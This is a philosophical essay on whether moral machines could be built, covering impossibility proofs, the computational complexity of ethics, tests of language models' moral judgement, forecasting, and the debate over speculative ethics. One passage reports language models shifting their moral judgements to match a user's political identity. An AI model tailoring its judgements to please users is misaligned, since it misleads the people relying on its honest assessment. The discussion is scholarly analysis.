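Some machines are easy to imagine but impossible to build. Suppose a program called the Inspector could read any other program and always predict correctly whether it will ever do harm. Someone could then write a program that runs a copy of the Inspector on itself and does the opposite of what the Inspector predicts. If the prediction is "harm", the program stops at once and harms nobody. If the prediction is "no harm", it deletes a hospital's records. The Inspector is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This argument adapts Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually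 stop.

Hume's defenders can reply that nobody had clearly imagined the Inspector, because nobody had thought through how it would handle every program. David Chalmers defends the step from conceivability to possibility only for what would still seem coherent after ideal reflection. That makes the principle more plausible but harder to use, since we don't know what ideal reflection would reveal. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. We can imagine either a computer printing a counterexample or a mathematician proving that there is none. At least one of these is impossible, but nobody knows which yet.

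Saul Kripke also argued that reflection alone cannot always show whether something we can imagine is possible. Before chemists analysed water, people could imagine water without hydrogen, and no amount of thought would have revealed a contradiction. But on Kripke's view, if water is H₂O, nothing without hydrogen could be water. Chalmers thinks a physical duplicate of a human being with no consciousness is conceivable and therefore possible. Some of his critics reply that it may be as impossible as water without hydrogen.

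The same doubt applies to full ethical agents, which in Moor's classification must be conscious. If consciousness depends on the chemistry of living cells, no silicon computer can be a full ethical agent, however easily we can imagine one. So when nobody has found a contradiction in a story about a machine, that is some evidence that the machine is possible, but not proof.

Proving that a machine is logically possible is only a small part of showing that it could be built. In *Logically Possible Machines*, Steinhart uses set theory to define machines of any degree of complexity, including transfinite ones, whose series of steps continues beyond every finite number. A philosopher could stipulate that a transfinite machine compares all the consequences of an act throughout an infinite future. That description may be consistent, but an engineer could not use it to start building the machine.

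### Proofs that no machine could do it

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. It is intractable if an algorithm exists but needs an unrealistic amount of time or memory. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. In *Complexity*, a chapter in a guide to the philosophy of computing, the philosopher Urquhart considers a computer that performs a million operations a second. For an input of size 500, a procedure that takes n² steps needs a quarter of a second, and one that takes n³ steps needs about two minutes. A procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps could need more than 35 years for an input of size 50.

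*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti 2024) argues that machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up cannot reason as humans do, and so cannot be moral agents. The abstract describes moral reasoning as "computationally intractable" for these machines because of the halting problem. But the halting problem is undecidable, which is different from being intractable, and a writer who relies on it has to show that moral reasoning requires solving it.

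It would be hard to show that a moral machine must solve the halting problem. A machine doesn't have to work out whether every possible program will stop in order to decide whether to tell a patient her diagnosis. Undecidable problems also have easy cases. For example, a program whose only instruction is "stop" will stop. There is no evidence that human beings can solve the halting problem in general, so the same standard would cast doubt on human moral agency too. Someone could answer that human moral reasoning isn't computation, but the argument would then rest on a claim about human minds that Turing's proof doesn't support.

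Such proofs also apply only to Turing machines, Turing's mathematical model of a computer, and to anything else that works by a step-by-step procedure. Copeland, in the chapter *Computation* of the same guide, points out that not all possible machines need share these limits. He considers it an open empirical question whether any actual physical process escapes them, whether people could use such a process, and whether one occurs in the human brain. *The Unexplained Intellect* is firmer, claiming that, quantum effects aside, it would be miraculous to find any physical system that does what a Turing machine could not do in a feasible time.

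This disagreement matters less for judging feasibility than it seems. A writer can avoid an impossibility proof by supposing that the machine is not a Turing machine, but the machine then depends on a device that nobody knows how to build.

Arguments that a machine must be possible deserve the same scrutiny. In 1980 the AI researcher Allen Newell argued that a universal computer can become any other system with the right instructions, and can therefore become generally intelligent. Copeland replies that a universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, but not every system we can specify. Newell's conclusion follows only if intelligence is something a Turing machine can produce, which was the point in dispute. Even if Newell was right about that, his argument would not specify the instructions.

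### How long a perfect planner would take

Urquhart complains that philosophers who write about computation often ignore the resources it requires. He illustrates this with Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. If resources don't matter, the computer can win easily. Its programmers limit the length of the conversation, list every possible exchange, and mark the ones in which the computer's answers sound human. The computer then looks up its replies.

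A look-up table that could pass the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense, but nobody could build it. If the interrogator has 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible opening messages of 100 characters, including gibberish, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table's size doesn't matter if a philosopher uses it to argue that passing the test doesn't require intelligence, because that argument is about concepts. But the size is a decisive objection if someone cites the table as evidence that engineers could build a convincing conversationalist.

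*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to moral machines. It begins with a machine that follows consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. To isolate the problem of choosing, the paper gives the machine an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reports how good any plan's outcome would be. If the machine only has to choose one action, it can check each in turn, and the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of actions. But if it can combine actions, the value of a plan may differ from the sum of its actions' values, just as two good ingredients can taste bad together. Four possible actions give 15 combinations to check. If the order matters, there are 64 plans, and that number grows faster than the number of combinations as more actions are added.

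Suppose the machine must choose a plan of 20 steps, with 10 options at each step. There are 10²⁰ such plans, and comparing them all at a billion a second would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. Comparing all the 10-step plans would take 10 seconds. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only three more steps in the same time. But a million of the original machines working in parallel could compare all the 20-step plans in about 28 hours, so anyone who calls such a calculation infeasible should say how much hardware they are assuming.

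Redoing other people's arithmetic is also worthwhile. Stenseke estimates in a preprint that comparing every combination of 60 salad ingredients at a billion a second would take 37 billion years. The correct figure is about 37 years, which is not obviously too long for a problem that a government cared about and could divide among many computers.

Comparing every plan would take that one machine 3,200 years, which is too long to be practical. Whether a faster method could find the best plan depends on how the steps affect one another. If a plan's value can be any number and follows no pattern, the machine can't safely skip any plan, because the one it skips might be the best. If each option does a fixed amount of good whatever else happens, the machine can choose the best option at each step after looking at only 200 options. If an option's value depends only on the option before it, dynamic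 programming can find the best plan by examining about 1,900 pairs of neighbouring options. Real moral problems usually have some pattern, but rarely one as simple as in these last two cases.

The machine could also look for a plan that is merely good enough. If it picks 1,000 plans at random and keeps the best, there is a greater than 99.99 per cent chance that this plan is in the top 1 per cent, and the comparison takes a millionth of a second. That may be fine for scheduling hospital visits. It would be useless if only one plan in a billion kept the patient alive, because nearly all of the top 1 per cent would then be fatal. Stenseke similarly points out that when we use approximation, we still have to decide how far from the best outcome is acceptable, and that this can vary from case to case.

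### What the complexity results leave open

After surveying results on planning, causal inference, logic, strategic interaction and learning, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion is well supported if "perfect" means finding the best answer, as a moral theory defines it, to every problem the theory poses. Some of the problems he surveys are undecidable, including one about planning without a time limit in an environment the machine can only partly observe. Most of the others are intractable if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Nearly all computer scientists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

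He also reports that approximation doesn't always help. For example, even estimating probabilities in a large network of causes and effects is hard in the worst case. A writer therefore can't dismiss every complexity result by saying that the machine will approximate.

But these results describe how the work grows in the hardest cases, and a machine may never meet those cases. Stenseke says that intractability is no great concern if the inputs stay small, and that many hard problems are manageable if one particular part of the input stays small, even when the rest is large. He also says that we may learn little from the results about a self-driving car, whose moral competence depends on its particular sensors, maps and tasks. Still, a problem with small inputs isn't always manageable. Urquhart describes a simple logical theory of whole numbers in which any circuit able to decide every sentence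 of up to 616 symbols would need at least 10¹²³ components, which would fill the known universe even if each were the size of a proton.

Moral rules can reduce the computation a machine needs when it acts, but they require work in advance. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, imagines a consequentialist robot that is still calculating when a fire breaks out, while a rule-following robot has already begun the evacuation. The second robot is quick only because its designers, or some earlier process of learning, had already enabled it to recognise a fire and select the rule that applies. A feasibility claim about a rule-following machine should include this earlier work.

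According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method does well on every possible task after seeing a fixed number of examples. To learn anything useful, a system needs built-in assumptions about its task, and its makers have to justify them. This supports Gloor's complaint that Metzinger never specified how his superintelligence would learn ethics. However, the theorems cover every logically possible task, while engineers care about the few that occur in practice. Stenseke notes that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, often succeeds even though nobody has a rigorous explanation of why it generalises so well.

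Human beings are the best reason to be cautious about concluding that a moral machine could not be built. Stenseke thinks that people probably face similar computational limits, yet they manage to be moral agents without comparing every plan. If so, intractability rules out moral perfection for both people and computers, but it does not show that a computer could never be as competent as a person. His Moral Tractability Thesis is that computational tractability constrains moral behaviour, problem-solving and cognition. He infers from it that an ethical theory meant to guide action should not demand calculations its followers can't perform.

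### What existing systems can do

If no proof rules the machine out, the writer should look at what engineers have built. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Patrick Hew, an Australian defence scientist, argues that an artificial agent can deserve moral praise only if its rules for behaviour and the mechanisms that provide them do not come entirely from external humans. He thought such systems would depart substantially from the technology and theory of the time and were unlikely to be built. He concluded that, with foreseeable technologies, people would keep full responsibility for the machine's behaviour and the machine would bear none.

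Hew's argument combines a conceptual condition with an empirical claim about technology. New machines can make the empirical claim out of date, but they can't refute the condition. Today's language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of human writing, are hard to judge by this condition. Programmers don't write most of the models' rules by hand, but people design the training, supply most of the text, and often rank the models' answers so that further training favours the preferred ones. On a strict reading of the condition, humans still supply everything, and Hew's conclusion stands however well the models perform.

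A critic could object that parents and teachers also supply most of a child's moral rules. Hew could reply that parents and teachers do not design the child's ability to learn. The critic would then have to ask why the origin of that ability should matter so much, and we cannot answer that question by testing a language model.

Moor's explicit ethical agents, which use ethical information to reach decisions, set a lower standard. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases for work on building ethical machines and chose 37 items from 706 results. After following up related work, they had 49 papers describing 48 machines. They required each machine to be explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, but they accepted designs detailed enough to implement as well as machines that had been built. The survey is good evidence that engineers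 can build ethical considerations into a program's decisions, but it does not establish that 48 competent explicit agents were in use. Three years later, Stenseke still found no benchmark for comparing such systems.

Language models have since produced more impressive results. In his 2025 thesis, Stenseke cites two studies by Dillion and colleagues. In the first, from 2023, the models matched human moral judgements almost perfectly. In the second, from 2024, they outperformed expert ethicists at giving trustworthy and thoughtful moral advice. The first study is close to Moor's test of comparing a machine's decisions with human ones, and the second is relevant to his test of asking a machine for justifications.

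Both results need careful interpretation. A system that matches most people's judgements has learned what most people think, which would include their prejudices. Stenseke also cites work from 2022 in which language models adjusted their moral judgements to a user's political identity. This may show skill at predicting opinions, but it makes it harder to tell which judgement, if any, is the model's own. To interpret the ratings of advice, readers need to know who the raters were and whether they knew where the advice came from. People can also find an answer thoughtful because it is well written. Neither study bears on whether a model is a full ethical agent, since neither measures consciousness or free will.

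Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, judges the systems of the time much less favourably. She argues that AI systems can in principle be moral agents without being conscious. But she finds that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She also thinks they show only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires, because they do not respond properly to moral reasons and lack moral understanding.

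Semler's conclusion is compatible with the results Stenseke cites, because a model could give excellent advice without responding to the reasons that make it excellent. Its advice may then go wrong when the case changes. Suppose a model says that a nurse should not give a patient a drug. A researcher could change the patient's name, which is morally irrelevant, and in another version add that the patient has now consented to the drug, which may be decisive. A system that responds to moral reasons should ignore the change of name and reconsider when consent is added. It should also handle cases that it could not have memorised from its training text.

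Passing such tests would strengthen the case that the model is a competent explicit agent. It is less clear whether the model would also meet Semler's requirements, because she requires mental states too, and philosophers disagree about which behaviour would be evidence of those.

A machine that judges well may still not act reliably. A robot could explain perfectly why it should not enter a patient's room and then go in anyway. Stenseke cites Wolf and colleagues (2023) for the claim that language models inevitably learn undesirable behaviour from their training texts, and that developers can inhibit this behaviour but never eliminate it. If that is right, no model trained this way can be perfectly safe, but it could fail every day or once in a thousand years, and someone deciding whether to use the machine needs to know which. A writer should therefore look for the failure rate in conditions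 like those where the machine would work.

Semler submitted her thesis in January 2025, and Dillion and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, so readers can't learn from these works what the latest systems do. A writer who relies on them should name the systems and the year, and look for newer tests before writing "AI cannot" or "AI can".

### Forecasts

A writer may need a forecast when a machine is possible but far from anything that exists. Turing made one of the most famous forecasts in 1950, when he predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

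Turing's forecast is well made because it gives a date and a standard that people can check. The date was wrong. Computers had the storage he predicted by 2000, but nobody had written a program that could play the imitation game well enough to meet his standard. He underestimated how long it would take to work out how to program them. Language models can now hold such conversations fluently, so the failure of his forecast in 2000 was not good evidence that the task was impossible.

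Forecasts about moral machines are usually much vaguer. When DeBaets asked in 2014 whether machines could meet her conditions for moral agency, she answered "Probably", while Hew, writing at about the same time, considered the prospect low. Much of their apparent disagreement about the future of engineering comes from their definitions. DeBaets allows the designers to supply a robot's orientation toward the good, whereas Hew's condition is about whether people supply all the rules and the mechanisms behind them. The same robot could therefore make both forecasts true. Neither forecast includes a date, so it is also hard to say when either would have failed.

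Moor was more careful in 2009, when he placed sophisticated explicit agents in the future without claiming to know when they would arrive. But "sophisticated" has no agreed threshold, so readers will disagree about whether a language model that gives good moral advice already qualifies.

A usable forecast specifies the machine, the date, the probability and what would count as success. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 30 per cent chance that by 2035 a hospital will use a robot that handles refusals of treatment as well as an experienced nurse, as judged by a panel that does not know which of the two it is assessing. The estimate may be poor, but people will be able to check whether the prediction came true. A single result reveals very little about the forecaster's skill, but if the forecaster makes many predictions at 30 per cent, about three in ten should come true.

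Surveys of experts are more informative than one philosopher's guess, but they share the problem of definitions, since experts who give different dates for the first "moral machine" may be imagining different machines. If half of them expect a machine within ten years and the other half think it will never exist, no single date represents their opinions. A writer should report the exact question, the kinds of expert who answered and the spread of their answers. The writer should also consider whether the respondents know about the part of the problem that is in doubt. A roboticist may be good at predicting when robots will be able to lift patients safely but no better than anyone else at judging whether a robot could be conscious.

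### Stating feasibility in a paper

Words such as "possible" and "feasible" hide most of these differences. A writer can be more exact by giving the machine a grade and stating the evidence for that grade.

| Grade | Evidence | What the writer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A proof that the description is contradictory or breaks a law of nature | Nobody can build the machine as described |
| 1 | A detailed description in which nobody has found a contradiction | The machine is conceivable and may be possible |
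| 2 | No conflict with known physics, and a computing cost that realistic hardware could meet | No known limit rules the machine out |
| 3 | Separate systems that each have one of the required capacities at the required level | The parts exist, but nobody has combined them |
| 4 | A system that does the whole task in tests | A prototype works under the test conditions |
| 5 | A system with a measured and acceptable failure rate in its intended setting | People can build and use the machine now |

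The Inspector gets grade 0 and Steinhart's transfinite machines get grade 1. Metzinger's superintelligence also gets grade 1, because he does not say how it reasons, so nobody can estimate how much computing it would need. DeBaets claims something close to grade 3 for her moral robot, but the rudimentary features she found in existing robots fall short of the required level.

The grade applies to a description of a machine, so the same machine can get different grades. A language model described as a source of moral advice may deserve grade 4, but if it is described as an agent that deserves praise for its advice, it gets a much lower grade on Hew's definition. In his thesis, Stenseke recommends starting from the practice in which a machine will work instead of from a moral theory, which helps with grading. "A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and accepts a refusal" is much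 easier to grade than "a Kantian robot" because the writer can list the situations it will meet and the actions it can take.

The parts of a machine can also have different grades. The lowest grade then applies to the whole machine, and the writer should say which part received it. For example, comparing 10-step plans in 10 seconds seems feasible, but the machine that does this also needs an oracle to tell it how good each outcome would be. A paper about a hospital version might say: "Comparing every 10-step treatment plan would take about 10 seconds at a billion plans a second. The machine would also have to predict how each plan would affect the patient, and we have found no system that can do this reliably. We therefore give the machine grade 2 and do not estimate when it could be built."

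## The dispute over judging machines that may never exist

Philosophers often judge moral machines that may be possible but that nobody yet knows how to build. Since 2007 they have argued about whether they should judge such machines at all. The dispute began over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its promoters were promising much longer lives, sharper minds and computers joined to brains. The dispute is now about AI, but most of the original objections and replies are still in use.

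### If and then

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes a mistake he calls foreshortening the conditional. Someone making this mistake starts with an "if", a technology that might come, and then moves to a consequence that demands attention now, as though the technology were inevitable.

His clearest example is immortality. He accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality was tantamount to murder. This conditional leaves open whether research into ageing will succeed. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality within a relevant period is already complicit in murder. A doubt about biology is treated as a moral failing, and supporting the research as a duty, however remote success may be.

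One of his shorter examples is the claim by some futurologists that if intelligent machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change criminal law so that courts can punish the machines themselves. He objects to the tense, because "we need to" implies that legislators should act now, when the condition supports only the claim that we would need to change the law if such machines arrived.

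Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. Someone might say that if present trends continue, the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades. People who heard such warnings asked whether the trend was real and what could stop it, instead of working out an ethics for life under water. Their questions were about the past and present, where the evidence is, and foreshortening means skipping them. The contrast is less sharp now, because philosophers and lawyers do ask what the world owes to people whose islands may disappear. But they can point to measured trends, and Nordmann's complaint is about people who ask such questions without that evidence.

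Nordmann blames opponents as well as enthusiasts, because a critic who writes a long book against human enhancement has accepted that the technology is coming, and so makes the promise more credible. He calls such debates "future friendly" even when the participants are morally outraged by the future they discuss. By the same reasoning, a campaigner who demands a ban on infallible robot judges makes the manufacturer's promise more credible. Nordmann also objects to being asked to justify his lack of interest, which he thinks Bostrom and Ord ask of him when they suspect opponents of enhancement of status quo bias. He thinks the people making the promise should produce the evidence.

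Nordmann does not object to thought experiments. Descartes imagined a demon that deceives us about everything we perceive, and Nordmann thinks philosophers can take such scenarios seriously enough to learn from them, provided they don't believe them. By that standard, Metzinger's anti-natalist superintelligence is acceptable, because Metzinger claims only that it is conceivable.

For everything else, Nordmann wants to replace the question "What will the future bring?" with "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" Suppose a company promises a robot that will make better end-of-life decisions than doctors by 2040. An ethicist who accepts the promise will ask whether every patient has a right to the robot. Nordmann would want her to ask what evidence the company has, which of doctors' current failings the robot is supposed to correct, and whether hiring more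 doctors would correct it sooner.

### Is ethical attention scarce?

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists were discussing implants that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which sends signals into the brain through electrodes. It relieves tremors and severe depression, but switching it on or off can also immediately alter a patient's mood.

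Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, turn this into an argument about how ethicists use their time. Moor and his co-editors on a nanoethics book had suggested that it is better to raise irrelevant concerns than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the other work ethicists could have done, such as studying the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how doctors, patients and hospitals deal with one another. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, go further and call the misuse of moral reflection a problem of distributive justice, because famine, exploitation and unequal health continue while philosophers write about reviving frozen corpses.

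The same complaint now covers moral machines. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) lists artificial moral agents among the speculative concerns that researchers should disregard in favour of present harms. It argues that these concerns merely extend ones already observable in how organisations make, sell and use AI.

There is little evidence that speculation displaces other work. Nordmann and Rip mention more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, but they don't say how many were speculative or show that these displaced work on deep-brain stimulation. King and colleagues have a better example in stem-cell research, where arguments about the moral status of embryos drew attention away from informed consent and the exploitation of women. But scientists were already destroying embryos, so those arguments were also about a present issue. The example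 shows that attention is limited, but it doesn't show that speculation diverts it from present issues.

The supply of philosophers' time is not fixed either, because funding for a new technology can pay for more philosophers. The Human Genome Project set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, which paid for work that might not otherwise have happened. But such funding may be tied to particular topics. Nordmann and Rip observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of its predicted uses.

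### Can we make sense of the question?

Nordmann's most ambitious claim is that questions about radically improved human beings are unintelligible, because anyone who imagines a better kind of person does so with the wants and values of the present kind. He thinks there is no vantage point from which to tell whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of such people would start beating one another up. He thinks enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a list of functions and asking for improvements to each, such as a longer life, a faster mind or less sleep. It's easy to say what "faster" means, but a person improved in all these ways need not be a better person.

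On his account, anyone who still wants to judge the distant future has only bad options. She can measure it against a fixed human nature, which history makes implausible. She can use today's standards, although the question is about a future in which they no longer hold. She can tell future people that she knows what is good for them, or she can refuse to judge at all.

Our own standards are enough to judge a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and accepts a refusal, because people like us will deal with it. We don't have to imagine ourselves as anything else. The charge has more force against a machine that is supposed to reason about morality better than any human being. To judge it, we would have to recognise better moral reasoning than we can produce, and we would again face Gloor's question of what the makers mean by "ethics".

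Even there, the charge seems too strong. People often recognise that a friend is wiser than they are, usually because her advice has turned out well and she can explain it. Nordmann himself finds it easy to imagine composing like Beethoven, because education and practice are familiar ways of getting better at music. A machine that gave better moral advice would at least improve on something we know how to assess. Its authority would be mysterious only if it reached conclusions, such as universal anti-natalism, that nobody could follow or check.

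### What two measurements can predict

Nordmann's best example of a disappearing "if" comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which let completely paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, a speed similar to natural speech might be possible by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress".

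"A similar rate of progress" could mean adding the same amount every year or multiplying by the same factor. To compare the results with speech, suppose someone speaks 150 words a minute and each word takes six characters, counting the space. At Nordmann's eight bits a letter, that is 7,200 bits a minute.

| Meaning of "a similar rate" | Speed in 2020 | Year in which it reaches natural speech |
|---|---|---|
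| Add 9.5 bits a minute every year | 173 bits a minute, or about 4 words | About 2760 |
| Multiply by 20 every four years | 1.4 million bits a minute, or about 30,000 words | About 2013 |

The two measurements fit both rules equally well, but the rules' predictions for 2020 differ by a factor of more than 8,000. Neither rule gives the workshop's forecast. To reach natural speech in 2020, the speed would have needed to grow by about 45 per cent a year, but it had more than doubled every year between 2002 and 2006. So the forecast must have come from somewhere other than the data.

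Nordmann suspects that it came from Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The computer industry used that law as a roadmap and worked to fulfil it, but nobody had such a roadmap for brain implants. He also doubts that there was any trend to extend. His argument, which looks weaker now than it did in 2007, is that a thought has a meaning and may not even be located in one person's brain, so progress in operating a device by concentration is not progress toward transmitting thoughts.

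### Guidance before the facts are in

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, some possible futures contain great harms or great benefits, and people must work out which are which before they can avoid the harms or pursue the benefits. For example, before anyone could select embryos without a genetic disorder, someone had to imagine doing it and decide that it was worth attempting. Ethicists should therefore consider future possibilities. If they refuse, science will develop without moral guidance, and they will be left to deal with the problems afterward.

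King and colleagues accept that some futures matter a great deal, but ask how ethicists can find them without evaluating infinitely many possibilities. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can dismiss most possibilities at a glance. Their response to Roache's rescue case is better. Roache points out that we would send a team to look for a child trapped in a cave even if the search would very probably fail. King and colleagues add more children in more caves, with too few rescuers to search them all at once, and conclude that the rescuers should not attempt the most hopeless searches while other children wait. Ethicists likewise have more problems than time. But the revised case assumes that each cave holds one child. If the least promising cave held a hundred, the choice would be much harder, and Roache is concerned with futures in which a great deal is at stake.

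She also argues that it is worth preparing for a time when no antibiotic works, although that time has not come. King and colleagues answer that the problem is already present, since resistant bacteria are killing patients. They still allow speculative issues a place in ethics, provided that ethicists weigh them against actual and imminent ones and assess the science realistically.

In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, Michelfelder (2011) draws on the history of environmental ethics to defend speculation in the ethics of computing. She argues that it can reveal overlooked values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and prompt questions that nobody would otherwise ask. An engineer testing a care robot will ask whether it gives the right dose, while someone who imagines a whole ward run by such robots may ask whether a hospital owes its patients at least one carer who can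 feel ashamed of a mistake. That question is worth asking about today's hospitals even if nobody ever builds the ward. Nordmann could agree, since he thinks philosophers should use imaginary cases in this way.

Grunwald argues that speculative reflection on future technology has a place but can never be applied ethics, and that philosophers must make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on. He calls it explorative philosophy instead. It includes hermeneutics (interpreting what a vision of the future means), anthropology (what the vision implies about human beings) and epistemology (how well founded the vision is). The name would tell readers not to expect instructions for a hospital or a parliament. But the claim that such work can never be applied ethics is too strong, because some facts about a technology are known before anyone has built anything with it.

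People knew early on, for example, that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste, however the power stations were designed. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, calls the study of such built-in issues the generic approach. It is reliable but misses issues that depend on particular products, so Brey prefers to add forecasts. He divides the work into three levels. At the technology level, ethicists examine features of the technology as a whole and should ask engineers about them. At the artifact level they examine kinds of product, and at the application level they examine particular uses of a product. For these last two levels, they should consult existing forecasts and question a wider group of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing experts.

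For moral machines, a technology-level question is whether anyone should delegate a moral decision to a device. An artifact-level question is whether a care robot needs to record everything its patient does. An application-level question is whether the same robot may overrule a confused patient at home with no nurse nearby. A philosopher could discuss the first question before anyone had built a prototype, but would need to know a lot about the robot to settle the last. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the whole debate, arguing that the critics really object to assessing the specific consequences of a concrete technology at a very early stage.

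Brey admits that there is no secure way to forecast future products. He criticizes the ETICA project, which surveyed emerging information technologies using predictions from government, academic and company texts. He complains that many of these predictions had no scientific forecasting behind them and that the project should have assessed them independently. Boenink and colleagues wrote scenarios in which technology changes people's moral beliefs as well as their habits. Brey values this but points out that predicting how a moral controversy will end is different from saying how it ought to end. For example, it wouldn't be right for robots to decide who gets a kidney just because most people in 2040 were content with it.

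Nordmann later extended his criticism to what he called "future talk" in the governance of technology. He argued that it can make one future seem fixed, distract people from what is happening, and give them an illusion of control. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, replies that Nordmann treats all anticipation as an attempt to know the future. Urueña distinguishes predictive, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic anticipation. The last means examining whether the visions people already hold are plausible and desirable. He thinks Nordmann's criticisms support this critical kind. It closely resembles Nordmann's 2007 proposal to ask why we should accept a promise.

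### Lazar's technological horizon

While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what it will do, and by the time anyone is certain, it may be too late to change it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites him to defend "sociotechnical speculative ethics", which tries to foresee harms from AI assistants in time to prevent them.

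The philosopher Seth Lazar defended anticipatory ethics in more detail in 2025. He thinks it is especially useful when technical progress is rapid, a discovery could soon be used throughout society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some way to influence those outcomes in advance.

Lazar thinks the first and third conditions are easily met. He admits that the second is contentious, since businesses often take years to adopt an invention. He answers that the companies doing or financing AI research also run software that billions of people use, and can add a new model with an update. The fourth condition distinguishes AI from earlier cases. An ethicist can advise a government on whether to permit human cloning, but she can't adjust the process so that it better serves human values. The designers of an AI system can change how it behaves before they release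 it. This is especially true of a moral machine, whose makers have to decide what it will count as a harm.

Lazar cites discrimination by algorithms as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities and proposed remedies, and the harm so far has been smaller than a reader of their work might have feared. He credits the warnings, perhaps rightly, but the harm would also have been smaller than people feared if the warnings were exaggerated. Some of his examples, such as facial recognition that worked less well for some groups than others, also concern products already in use, so Nordmann could claim them as successes for attention to the present.

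Lazar's method depends on what he calls the technological horizon, the limit of the futures we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and society. If we imagine any AI system we like, few rules constrain us and there is nothing for anyone to work on. If we also let the rest of society change freely, we have to invent a whole world before we can say anything about the machine.

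Within the horizon, Lazar asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. His main example is the language model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Such agents might stall for years because they impress people in demonstrations but fail too often in practice. They might come to use a computer as well as a competent person does, or they might far surpass people. Lazar's argument doesn't depend on which of these happens. He observes that large platform companies will probably supply many of the agents, and that an agent acting for millions of users could give its supplier still more power over them. People can start designing against that hazard without knowing whether it will come about.

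Transformative AI is harder to judge. Lazar uses the term for systems that would rapidly change almost every part of society and whose abilities we cannot foresee in detail. He describes three ways of approaching it.

The most cautious approach is to examine someone else's vision on its own terms. If a company says it wants to build a safe superintelligence, a philosopher can ask how citizens would keep democratic control over it. An obedient and harmless superintelligence could still take decisions away from citizens, so a company that has not considered the question is already open to criticism.

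A bolder way is to look for assumptions in present moral and political theory that the technology would undermine. Most theories assume that persons have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another. An artificial person might copy itself or merge with another. If a program made a promise and then split into two, which of them would have to keep it? The philosopher only needs to show that existing theories don't yet answer this question, not predict the society that would face it.

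The most ambitious approach is to write the ethics or political theory of the transformed world itself. Lazar thinks this is riskier, and that such work should at least explain how society would get there from here.

Lazar suspects that transformative AI lies within the horizon, though he allows that reasonable people disagree. He thinks it will probably resemble present systems in its basic design and be built by the same companies, and that society is stable enough in outline for sensible projections. The argument from design is weak. Lazar says a transformative system will likely resemble current ones in the way that DeepSeek's R1 resembles GPT-2, a much earlier language model. But understanding GPT-2's design did not tell people what its successors would be able to do, and by Lazar's own account many experts were still surprised after mid-2022. There is also a tension in the argument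 from stability, because the horizon requires us to hold society relatively fixed, while transformative AI by definition would not leave it fixed for long. Lazar recognizes this and says that holding everything else constant would then be the greater mistake, but that gives up one of the two constraints that made the horizon useful.

### Can a conditional claim feed hype?

Lazar denies that claims about what would follow from certain capabilities can plausibly contribute to hype. Logically, he has a point, because a claim such as "If a robot judged refusals of treatment better than nurses do, hospitals ought to use it" can be true even if there is no chance of such a robot, and a person can assert it without promising one.

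However, readers learn from an author's choice of topic as well as from what the author asserts. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed technologies will arrive, and that ethicists discuss 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. A reader who knows only that ethicists are discussing a technology can reasonably raise the estimated chance of its arrival from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, because 8 of the 26 technologies discussed will arrive. If ethicists instead choose topics because they are dramatic, regardless of how likely they are, the same reader will still raise the estimate but will be wrong to do so, even if every ethicist has been careful to write "if".

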